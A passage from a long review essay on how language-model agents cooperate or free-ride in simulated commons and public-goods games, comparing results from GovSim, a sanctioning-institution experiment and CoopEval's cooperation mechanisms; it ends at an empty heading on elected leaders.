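| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

The average improvement was 4 months, but it varied widely between models and scenarios. The one-sentence prompt turned immediate collapse into a full year of fishing for some models and had no effect on others. It worked best in the fishery, where the average improvement was 6.0 months, excluding the two models already at the maximum, compared with 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution scenario. The strangest result was that Llama-3-70B, when given the prompt, saved the lake and the river in every run but still used up the grass in the first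 month every time, although the arithmetic is identical.

Survival rates are less encouraging. Across the fourteen models and three scenarios, 17 of 210 runs lasted the full year without the prompt and 78 did with it. Adding one sentence more than quadrupled the number of surviving runs, but nearly two thirds of the groups still destroyed their resource within the year, even though every agent had been given a correct warning.

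An earlier version of the paper includes fishery results for several models that the later version dropped. With the universalisation prompt, survival time rose from 1 month to 12 for DBRX and from 2.4 to 12 for Mistral Large. It fell slightly for Mistral Medium, from 2.0 months to 1.4, which Piatti and colleagues attributed to randomness in Mistral's service.

The prompt also raised GPT-4o's average catch in the fishery from 71 tons per agent to 117. Its agents had been catching less than they safely could, and an appeal for restraint would be unlikely to make them catch more. They seem to have used the prompt to work out how much they could safely take.

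### The replication

Curvo and colleagues repeated the test in the fishery, running each model three times with the prompt and three times without it. Their results for twelve models follow.

| Model | Months without prompt | Months with prompt | Tons per agent with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12 | 120.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12 | 66.1 |
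| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120.0 |

The table omits catches without the prompt because some of the published figures are impossible. Curvo and colleagues report averages of 26 to 33 tons per agent for several models that lasted a single month, but five agents sharing a lake of 100 tons can't average more than 20. Their description of the two Qwen models also conflicts with their tables, which show the larger model improving a lot and the smaller one hardly at all. Neither problem affects the main finding.

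That finding clearly confirms the prompt's effect in the fishery. Six of the models tested in both studies had room to survive longer, and they improved by an average of 4.8 months in the original study and 6.1 in the replication. Each setting had only three runs, but chance would not easily produce a jump from 1 month to 12 in all three. GPT-4o-mini showed the neatest change. With the prompt, its five agents halved their catch to exactly 10 tons each every month, the best possible result.

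The models that already survived without the prompt could improve only their yield, and only GPT-4o had much room to do so. Its average catch rose from 71 tons to 116, very close to the original result. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo were already at or near the maximum.

The prompt fails most clearly with the two Llama-2 models, which destroyed the lake in the first month with or without it. In the original study, Llama-2-13B also didn't improve in any scenario. A model may need a minimum level of ability to connect a statement about everyone's catch with its own choice. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, though, because Llama-3-8B has fewer parameters than Llama-2-13B and went from 2 months to 12 with the prompt.

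Curvo and colleagues did not test the prompt in the pasture or river scenarios, so their study does not show whether its weaker and more erratic effect there would replicate.

### Why it might work

Defenders of the universalisation prompt believe it works by showing agents the collective consequences of a choice as they make it. Piatti and colleagues introduced it to make agents more aware of the long-term effects of their actions on the community, and Curvo and colleagues similarly describe it as a way to address agents' inability to predict those effects. The prompt is thus a practical application of the foresight explanation.

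The prompt's timing supports the case for it. Agents have the prompt at the first harvest, before any conversation, which is when most of the failed groups collapsed. Levine and colleagues suggest that universalisation might do for a single mind what negotiation does for a group. If so, it suits the point in GovSim when agents cannot yet negotiate.

The short arithmetic tests support them too. GPT-3.5 rarely found the safe catch unless the question stated that everyone would catch the same amount. The universalisation prompt supplies that assumption, and with it GPT-3.5 lasted far longer in the fishery in both studies. GPT-3.5 seems to have been able to follow the reasoning once it was given the first step.

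The explanation also doesn't require the agents to become kinder. An agent that follows GovSim's instruction about long-run income only needs to see that a large catch now means a small one later. Levine described the human habit to MIT News in similarly practical terms, as a way of working out which actions are "sustainable in my community".

A free-rider could reply, however, that everyone taking more than 10 tons would ruin the lake, but not everyone will, so one agent may as well take 15. The prompt doesn't address this, since it describes only the case in which all five take too much. Kant would say that the free-rider is making an exception of himself, but this treats universalisation as a moral demand rather than a forecast. GovSim's agents rarely test the objection because they are five copies of one model with the same sentence in memory, so whatever persuades one of them will probably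 persuade the rest.

The prompt also depends on somebody knowing how much each agent can take without depleting the resource. GovSim calculates this amount from the exact stock, the exact growth rate and the number of agents. Ostrom's fishers had no such figure, and neither would AI assistants that overload an online service whose capacity they don't know.

Another possible explanation for all these results is that an agent simply treats the number as a quota and never considers what would happen if everyone exceeded it. Silverio et al. favour this explanation after confirming that the prompt works, but the runs described here can't show which explanation is right, because every agent that received the principle also received the number.

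## The view that reasoning makes models free-ride

In a public-goods game, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models with reasoning training gave less to the shared pool than models without it, and one of the reasoning models drifted towards giving nothing. If agents exhaust a lake because they fail to think ahead, training them to think for longer should have had the opposite effect. The game closely follows an experiment with people, which shows how well a group can do under much the same rules.

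### People and the power to punish

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes that experiment, which first appeared in 2006 as joint work with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Eighty-four people played for 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round, every player chose between a sanctioning institution and a sanction-free one. Both ran a public-goods game in which members each received 20 tokens, gave as many as they liked to a pool, and shared 1.6 times the total equally. The sanctioning institution added a second step, in which members saw what each of the others had given and could spend more tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 from the recipient.

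Only 37 percent of people joined the sanctioning institution in the first round. They earned an average of 38.1 tokens, compared with 44.4 for everyone else, because some members punished free-riders heavily. But contributions in the sanction-free institution soon fell. From the fifth round on, people who gave at least 15 tokens in the sanctioning institution earned more than people who gave 5 or fewer outside it, and players began to move. By the last round, 93 percent were in the sanctioning institution, where they gave an average of 19.4 tokens out of 20, while the few who stayed outside gave nothing.

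Eighty percent of the players who switched to the sanctioning institution gave more than they had the round before, and 27 percent went from giving nothing to giving everything. Most also started punishing others as soon as they arrived. A player who cared only about money would have contributed to avoid punishment but left the punishing to others. Gürerk attributes the difference to conformity. In the early rounds, a minority of about 15 percent had given generously and punished those who didn't, at considerable cost to themselves, and the newcomers copied them.

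The result has replicated well. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, and five of them met every criterion set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, most players still ended up in the sanctioning institution, but they didn't earn significantly more there.

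### The same choice for seven agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced the 12 people with seven copies of a language model and shortened the game to 15 rounds, but kept the payoffs. The program shuffles the labels on the agents' records every round, so an agent can see that another gave nothing but can't tell whether it was the same one as the round before.

The first stage is an ordinary public-goods game among the members of each institution. In the second stage, a member of the sanctioning institution earns

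20 − *g* + *r* − 3*p*,

where *g* is the number of tokens it spends on rewards and punishments, *r* is the number of reward tokens it receives and *p* the number of punishment tokens. The round's earnings are the sum of the two stages. If everyone gives everything and nobody punishes, each agent averages 32 + 20 = 52 tokens. If nobody gives anything, each gets 20 + 20 = 40.

The 20 in the second-stage formula is a separate endowment to pay for sanctions. The paper describes it as going to members of the sanctioning institution, but agents in the sanction-free institution almost certainly received it too. Everyone did in the human game, and a sample record in the paper lists an agent in the sanction-free institution with a second-stage payoff of exactly 20. Without the endowment, these agents would start every round 20 tokens behind, and joining the sanction-free institution would be an obvious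 mistake.

The published earnings confirm this. Every token an agent contributes adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings. Rewards only move tokens between agents, and punishments destroy them. Agents running on o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and chose the sanctioning institution 28 percent of the time. If agents had received the second endowment only in that institution, they could have averaged at most 28.8 tokens a round, but they averaged 39.8.

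It is less certain whether the agents understood this. Another version of the prompt mentions the extra tokens only for the sanctioning institution. An agent that believed only that institution gave extra tokens, and wanted to earn as much as possible, would have joined it at once, yet o1-mini joined only 29 percent of the time with that prompt. It may have learned otherwise from the records of earlier rounds, which show what everybody earned.

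### The cost of deterring a free-rider

If all seven agents join the sanctioning institution, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to each agent. An agent that contributes nothing keeps its 20 tokens but receives about 4.6 fewer from the pool, so it gains 15.4 by free-riding. Each punishment token takes away 3 tokens. Five would leave the free-rider 0.4 tokens ahead, so it takes six to make free-riding unprofitable.

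If each of the other six agents sends one of those six tokens, the cost to each is small, and each gains 4.6 tokens in every later round in which the offender contributes fully. But an agent that sends nothing gets the same 4.6 tokens as long as the others send enough. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and agents are tempted to free-ride on it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma. If each agent plans to send one token and a single agent holds back, the offender still comes out ahead. A binding contract could solve this, but the agents cannot make one.

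The temptation to give nothing also depends on how many agents join. In an institution with two members, each token returns 0.8, so giving nothing saves only 4 tokens and two punishment tokens are enough to deter it. Since the agents choose again every round whether to join, the number of punishment tokens needed can change.

Rewards can also make contributing worthwhile, but they take more tokens than punishment. A contributor would have to receive 16 more reward tokens than a free-rider to make up for the 15.4 it gives up. If all seven agents sent and received 16 each, they would break even on the rewards. But they would have to do this every round, and any one of them could save 16 tokens by sending none. A threat of punishment uses no tokens as long as everyone complies. By the end of the human experiment, high contributors who punished others had earnings less than 2 percent below those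 of high contributors who didn't.

### How much each model gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested four non-reasoning models and three reasoning models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. In the table, free-riding means giving 5 tokens or fewer, and the percentages are shares of all the agents' decisions.

| Model | Runs | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
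|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 5 | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 5 | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
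| o1-preview | 1 | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every non-reasoning model gave more on average than every reasoning model, and no non-reasoning model ever gave 5 tokens or fewer. The split is striking, but some of the averages come from little data. A run of o1-preview cost about $55, roughly 200 times as much as a run of Llama-3.3-70B, so the team ran it only once. They also ran o3-mini at high effort only once. Seven agents playing 15 rounds produce 105 contributions, but these are far from independent because the agents respond to one another, and one early defection might have shaped everything that followed.

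The paper also compares the models with people. Llama-3.3-70B's 18.7 tokens slightly exceed the human average of 18.3, but the human figure covers only people who were in the sanctioning institution at the time. Across both institutions, people gave only about 9 tokens in the first round, close to what o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort averaged over the whole game. But people then taught each other to give more, while o1-mini's contributions fell.

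The models' contributions followed four patterns over time. All four non-reasoning models were "increasingly cooperative" and kept contributing a lot, mostly in the sanctioning institution. The o1-mini agents were "increasingly defecting", leaving the sanctioning institution and eventually giving nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini showed "no change" and kept giving around 10 tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini were "unstable", swinging between cooperating and defecting.

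Only o1-mini clearly fits the view that reasoning leads models to free-ride. Every round, o3-mini gave half its tokens, which is not the best choice for either the agent or the group and looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation. The unstable pattern comes from just two runs, one for each model. In both, about 95 percent of contributions were either at least 15 tokens or at most 5, so the agents rarely gave amounts near the averages of 9.2 and 12.6.

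The o3-mini results are the most useful in the table for judging the effect of reasoning, because only the effort changes between them. Average contributions rise with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, whereas they should fall if more reasoning led to more free-riding. At high effort, though, the agents free-rode in 30 percent of their decisions and earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have received if nobody had contributed.

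These poor earnings come mainly from punishment rather than low contributions. If each agent gave 12.6 tokens and nobody punished, each would earn 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or about 47.5 tokens. The missing 10.6 tokens must have been lost to punishment. Each punishment token removes 4 tokens from the group, 1 from the sender and 3 from the recipient, so each agent spent an average of between two and three punishment tokens per round. The same formula gives 48.2 tokens for GPT-4o, whose agents almost never punished and earned 48.1.

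Heavy punishment also occurred with GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model. Its agents never free-rode, but they lost about 7.5 tokens a round to punishment and so earned less than o1-preview's agents, who free-rode about half the time. The paper's statement that non-reasoning models consistently earned more is therefore not quite right.

### Rewards instead of punishment

Every model sent more rewards than punishments, whereas people sent 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the cooperative models understand deterrence or simply tend toward friendly interactions. In the second case, their cooperation might not last.

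The human evidence gives some reason to worry. In Gürerk's data, people gave about 0.44 tokens more in the next round for each punishment token they received. Rewards had no clear effect and may have reduced contributions slightly. In a further experiment, people could choose between an institution without sanctions and one that allowed only rewards. Contributions under the reward system started fairly high and then dwindled, whereas an institution that allowed only punishment did as well as one that allowed both.

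Llama-3.3-70B's contributions did not decline over 15 rounds, possibly because its agents sent many rewards. The agents earned 4.4 tokens a round less than their contributions would have brought without punishment, which implies about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent. If the published ratio of punishment to rewards, 0.06, counts tokens, each agent also sent about 18 reward tokens a round, almost its entire second endowment. Contributing becomes worthwhile for an agent if it brings 16 extra reward tokens. So if the rewards went mainly to contributors, contributing everything may have been in each agent's own interest.

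It's also possible that sanctions had little influence on the agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares public-goods games with and without a punishment stage. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, whatever the size of the model. People sometimes retaliate after being punished, but the agents did not. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it sent in the next.

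If agents generally behave this way, the sanctioning institution may help them much less than it helps people. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always joined it and gave a lot, but they might have given just as much without it. The other results in the table are mixed. o3-mini at medium effort always joined but gave only 11 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini joined 59 percent of the time and gave almost 15.

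### The reasons the agents gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' written justifications into 15 kinds, allowing more than one per decision, and then compared the four patterns of behaviour.

When explaining how much they gave, agents that became more cooperative argued for cooperation 91.5 percent of the time, while agents that increasingly defected did so 28.1 percent of the time. The defecting agents appealed to the Nash equilibrium or similar ideas in 35.9 percent of their explanations, compared with 3.6 percent for the cooperative agents, and to free-riding in 28.3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

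Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a contrast between concern for the group and self-interested calculation, but the cooperative agents also talked about their own earnings. A Llama-3.3-70B agent, for example, justified giving all 20 tokens as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Economic reasons of some kind appeared in 86 percent of the cooperative agents' explanations and 92 percent of the defecting agents'. Moral reasons appeared in no more than 2 percent of either group's explanations.

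That claim is wrong for a single round. In a group of seven, the agent's own payoff falls by 15.4 tokens when it gives 20. The same agent then mentions that a large contribution might influence how others reward it, which is a better argument. Still, some of the cooperation in this experiment may come from models that haven't noticed the dilemma, and they could stop cooperating once somebody explains the arithmetic.

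The reasons o1-mini's agents gave for choosing an institution seem rather human. They cited a wish to avoid risk 37 percent of the time and complexity 27 percent of the time. The cooperative agents cited risk 6 percent of the time and hardly ever mentioned complexity. Most people also avoided the sanctioning institution at first, but they changed their minds when they saw what its members earned. o1-mini's agents could see everyone's earnings and left anyway.

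These explanations are limited evidence about causes. The team grouped the agents by behaviour before comparing their reasons, and o1-mini is the only model in the increasingly defecting group. An agent that gives nothing is bound to mention free-riding more when explaining its choice than one that gives everything. Each prompt also includes the agent's own recent explanations, so an agent that has written that giving nothing is the best strategy will see that conclusion again when it next chooses. This could help to make it repeat a choice that it first made almost by chance.

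### Different numbers and different wording

To see whether the results depended on the game's details, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules for the most cooperative model and the least cooperative one. The table shows the share of their tokens that the agents gave. Each variation is a single run.

| Version of the game | Llama-3.3-70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 27% |
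| Multiplier of 1.2 | 94% | 20% |
| Multiplier of 2.5 | 94% | 7% |
| Punishment takes 1 token, not 3 | 94% | 31% |
| Punishment costs the sender 3 tokens, not 1 | 92% | 17% |
| Endowment of 10 tokens | 95% | 50% |
| Endowment of 40 tokens | 86% | 15% |

Llama-3.3-70B gave far more than o1-mini in every version, so the gap between these two models doesn't depend on one choice of numbers. The tests don't show whether the same is true of the seven other rows of the results table, where the differences are smaller.

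Llama-3.3-70B hardly reacted to changes in the game. When a punishment token takes only 1 from its target, deterring a free-rider in a group of seven requires 16 tokens instead of six. An agent that contributed mainly to avoid punishment should then have given less, but Llama-3.3-70B gave as much as before. Its cooperation is reliable in these tests, though it seems closer to a fixed habit than to a response to how the game works.

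o1-mini's contributions varied a lot, and not always in the direction one would expect. It gave least with a multiplier of 2.5, although cooperation is then worth far more to the group and each token costs its giver less. With only one run per version, this could easily be chance.

The team also reworded the prompt as a story about a community project, in which members "invest" and choose between an "Independent" group and an "Accountable" one. Llama-3.3-70B behaved as before, but the share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding fell by a third, from 69 to 46 percent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the wording did not significantly change the core behaviour, and o1-mini did remain much less cooperative than Llama-3.3-70B. But the drop is large for a change in wording alone, and a few more runs would have shown whether it was real.

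The experimenters meant to leave the agent's goal open, but the original wording may well have encouraged free-riding. It opens by telling the agent that it is in "a public goods game", whose textbook answer is to give nothing. The sample history in the paper also shows the agent its rank in each round, apparently by earnings. A model that infers from its rank that it is in a contest has a further reason not to give, because contributing always leaves it worse off relative to the other members.

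### Selfishness or sensitivity to incentives

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) disputes the idea that reasoning makes models less cooperative. It covers eight models in games where agents can gossip about how others have behaved. The reasoning models cooperated when a good reputation made it worthwhile, but not when cooperating could bring no future benefit. Ordinary chat models sometimes cooperated even when it was against their interests. On this account, reasoning models respond more to incentives, and o1-mini gave nothing because the shuffled labels left it no reputation to protect.

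Results from newer models point the same way. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in a repeated game. Their choices depended more on the other player's strategy than non-reasoning models' choices did. In a harmony game, where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, only the reasoning models cooperated every time. Each model had only one run per condition, but a model with a general tendency to defect is unlikely to have cooperated every time.

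However, incentives don't fully explain o1-mini's behavior. Its agents could use the sanctioning institution to make cooperation worthwhile, and each would have earned 12 more tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully than if everyone free-rode. People came to cooperate under these rules, but o1-mini's agents did not.

Self-interest doesn't require free-riding in this game either. The printed prompts give the number of the current round but not the total, so the agents had no announced last round to reason backwards from. Suppose all seven follow the grim trigger, giving everything until somebody fails to, and nothing after that. An agent that breaks the rule gains 15.4 tokens once and loses 12 in every later round, so a selfish agent should keep to the rule if it expects at least two more rounds. An agent has no reason to keep giving once the other six have stopped. But o1-mini's agents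 seem to have settled on the best choice for a single round without looking for anything better, which is closer to poor foresight than to an excess of reasoning.

The choice of models makes it even harder to attribute the free-riding to reasoning. All three reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the non-reasoning models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. OpenAI's reasoning and non-reasoning models also differed in more than reasoning training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that training. The o3-mini comparison avoids this problem, and it found that average contributions went up.

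The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* therefore claims more than the experiment supports. The results do support the abstract's more careful claim that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. They also matter in practice, since a group of agents that free-ride because nobody can identify them does as much damage as a group of selfish ones. But the models are old. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented the work in October 2025 but ran the games between January and March of that year. The newer reasoning models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* did not all behave alike, even in the last round, when a player can no longer gain from the other's future goodwill.

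## The view that the rules of the game decide

If reasoning models respond mainly to incentives, the obvious remedy is to change the incentives. Tewolde argues for this on practical grounds. A moral prompt affects only the agents that receive it, and nobody can make every owner supply one when the agents belong to many different owners. But the operator of the platform where the agents interact controls its rules, and can choose rules under which even a selfish agent does best by cooperating.

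Owners may also have a reason to leave the moral prompt out. Suppose three agents start with one point each and can keep it or put it into a pool, which the program multiplies by 1.5 and splits equally. If moral prompts persuade two agents to contribute and the third keeps its point, the two contributors end with 1 point each and the third with 2. An owner who compares these results will conclude that the moral prompt lowers earnings. Tewolde doubts that owners would keep an instruction to give up earnings under much of this pressure.

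### Four ways to make giving pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this three-player game and three other dilemmas to compare four cooperation mechanisms, which are rule changes that can give self-interested players a reason to cooperate. Without a mechanism, each player ends with 1.5 points if all three give and 1 point if nobody does. But a player gets back only 0.5 of each point they give, so giving a point leaves them half a point worse off.

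Under repetition, the same three players stay together. After each round there is an 80 percent chance of another, and the players can see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Suppose the other two play grim trigger, meaning they stop giving for good once someone free-rides. A free-rider then gains half a point once and loses half a point in every later round. Four more rounds follow on average, so the expected loss is 2 points for a gain of 0.5. Against this strategy, giving is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above 50 percent.

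Reputation works between players who keep changing partners. Each player sees its new partners' records, so later partners may refuse to give to a free-rider. However, this punishment also damages the record of the honest player who refuses. If player A keeps its point because player B is a known free-rider, A's next partner may mistake A for a free-rider. CoopEval therefore has two versions of reputation. One shows only what the partners did in recent rounds. The other also shows whom they played with and how those players had behaved before, which helps players tell a punisher from a free-rider.

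Under mediation, players can delegate their choice to a mediator, which sees how many have delegated and makes the same choice for all who did. Everyone knows its plan in advance. A good plan for the three-player game is to give if all three delegate and to keep the points otherwise. Each player then gets 1.5 points if all three delegate, while a player that stays out gets at most 1, because the mediator keeps the other two players' points. The requirement that all three delegate matters a lot, because if the mediator gave on behalf of anyone who delegated, a player could stay out and get 2 points while the other two got 1 each.

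A contract attaches payments to actions. It might require a player who keeps its point to pay 1 point, split equally between the other two. A lone free-rider then ends with 1 point instead of 2, and the two givers end with 1.5 each instead of 1. Giving is now the better choice whatever the others do. The contract takes effect only if all three players sign it.

The agents have to design the mediator or contract themselves. Each agent proposes one, and then all the agents vote for as many proposals as they like. The program picks the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random.

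### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can work in principle. If a one-off game has a Nash equilibrium and some other outcome would be better for every player, adding any one of them allows the players to get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy at any point in the game, including points the players would not normally reach. It therefore rules out cooperation that rests on threats nobody would carry out.

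Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation also needs the fuller records. If players see only their partners' own histories, or only a limited number of past rounds, the proof gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that players would have no reason to carry out. Agents in the experiments see only three past rounds, so this limit applies there to both repetition and reputation.

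The theorem also doesn't rule out failure, because universal free-riding remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. For example, if the other two players are going to reject a contract, the third gains nothing by signing it. An agent has to spot the cooperative equilibrium and expect the others to spot it too, and only an experiment can show whether language models do.

### What six models did

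Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played in mixed groups and made more than 50,000 decisions.

Besides the public-goods game, they played three two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other earns nothing. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, but the seller who chose it gets a bonus of 2 and the other gets a penalty of 2, so selfish sellers undercut each other down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

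Without a mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time but still free-rode in about 80 percent of public-goods games. Gemini 3 Flash defected with its reasoning on or off, so a model evidently doesn't need reasoning to free-ride. However, the prompt told every agent to maximise its own points, which in a one-off dilemma means defecting. The result is therefore weak evidence about what these models would do if the prompt left the goal open, as the prompt in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game did.

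The table shows how the models did under each mechanism. In the first two columns of results, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives points in the public-goods game, where players earn 1 if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All four games | All four games, after selection | Public-goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
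| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Reputation, partners' own records | 0.32 | not tested | 1.09 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not tested | 1.05 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

Contracts and mediation worked best on average, but results varied widely between games. Repetition recovered 77 percent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89 percent in the trust game, but only a third in the public-goods game, which is the closest of the four to a commons. One likely reason is that an agent in a group of three can't punish a free-rider without also hurting the other member. Contracts avoid this problem because only the free-rider pays, and they recovered 88 percent of the possible gain in the public-goods game.

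The models also fared very differently from one another. This table gives their average points in the public-goods game.

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation, own records | Mediation | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.33 | 1.64 |
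| GPT-5.2 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.78 |

A contract can evidently raise the group's total and still leave one signer worse off than before. With a contract, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had given anything, while Qwen3-30B earned more than it would have under full cooperation. Transfers under a contract only move points between players, so other models must have gained some of what Claude lost. Claude's average varied widely between the three repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues say it can be overly nice under contracts.

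### When partners change

Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed every round. Tewolde suspects that reputation is harder for a model to use than a contract because the model has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts, whereas a contract states the new incentives. This would also explain why the fuller records, which the theorem requires, led to worse results. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58 percent of the agents' reasoning under reputation, more than under any other mechanism.

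Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cooperated because it earned them more points. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter records, average earnings fell from 1.54 points to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent. A higher chance of another round gives a selfish player more reason to protect its reputation, so earnings should have risen or stayed the same.

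### When better earners replace the rest

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if owners kept switching to whichever models earned more. They began with equal shares of the six models, then repeatedly raised the shares of those that earned more than average. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o disappeared from the population and cooperation fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population became almost fully cooperative.

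This is the best evidence for changing the rules, because it answers the worry that competition will eliminate cooperative agents. But the agents did not learn. The calculation reuses the results of the original matches, and the gains come from a change in who plays whom. In one public-goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second-best earner and finished second-worst, probably because the partners it had profited from became rarer. The population also contained only these six models, and none was built to exploit a mechanism, though an owner under real competitive pressure might well try to build one that does.

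### Reputation and norms in other experiments

In CoopEval, agents had to play with whomever they met, but in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) they could choose their partners. The paper's system is called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent writes a short verdict on its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep that partner for future rounds. It can also share its opinion with others as gossip. Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, an investment game and a resource-sharing game with voluntary participation. Cooperation collapsed without RepuNet in all three games but lasted with it. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off those that exploited others. Removing any one part of the system lowered cooperation.

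*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* objects that RepuNet relies on placing altruistic agents in the group at the start. If so, the experiment does not show that reputation alone can bring selfish agents to cooperate. It is also unclear how much the approach would help a commons like the lake. An agent can refuse to trade with a cheat, but a fisher can't stop a neighbour from fishing by refusing to deal with him. A bad reputation would have to lead to something that affects the catch, such as a fine.

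*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) includes fines of this kind in its simulation of a shared resource. The agents don't know how their choices lead to payoffs and have to learn from what happens to them and to others. Each round, they decide how much effort to put into harvesting and may pay to punish another member. They then propose group norms and vote on them, and everyone sees the winning text in the next round.

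Learning from successful members is risky in a commons, because the heaviest harvester usually earns the most until the resource runs out. Punishment has to make overharvesting less profitable than restraint. In a version of the simulation with simple rule-following agents, each agent picks another at random, inspects it with probability *m*, and punishes a violation with probability *p* by imposing a penalty β. If all agents use the same probabilities, a violator's expected penalty is at most *mp*β per round, so overharvesting is still profitable whenever the extra catch is worth more than that. Punishing also reduces the punisher's own earnings, so agents that inspect less tend to earn more, and others may copy them. In simulations with ten such agents, cooperation faded after the experimenters switched punishment off in round 15.

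Language-model agents read how others have fared, write norms in ordinary language, and judge for themselves who deserves punishment, rather than copying one another's numbers. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and social learning can lead different models towards cooperation, but that the models differed systematically in how well they sustained it, so the rules alone did not determine the outcome.

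### Elected leaders

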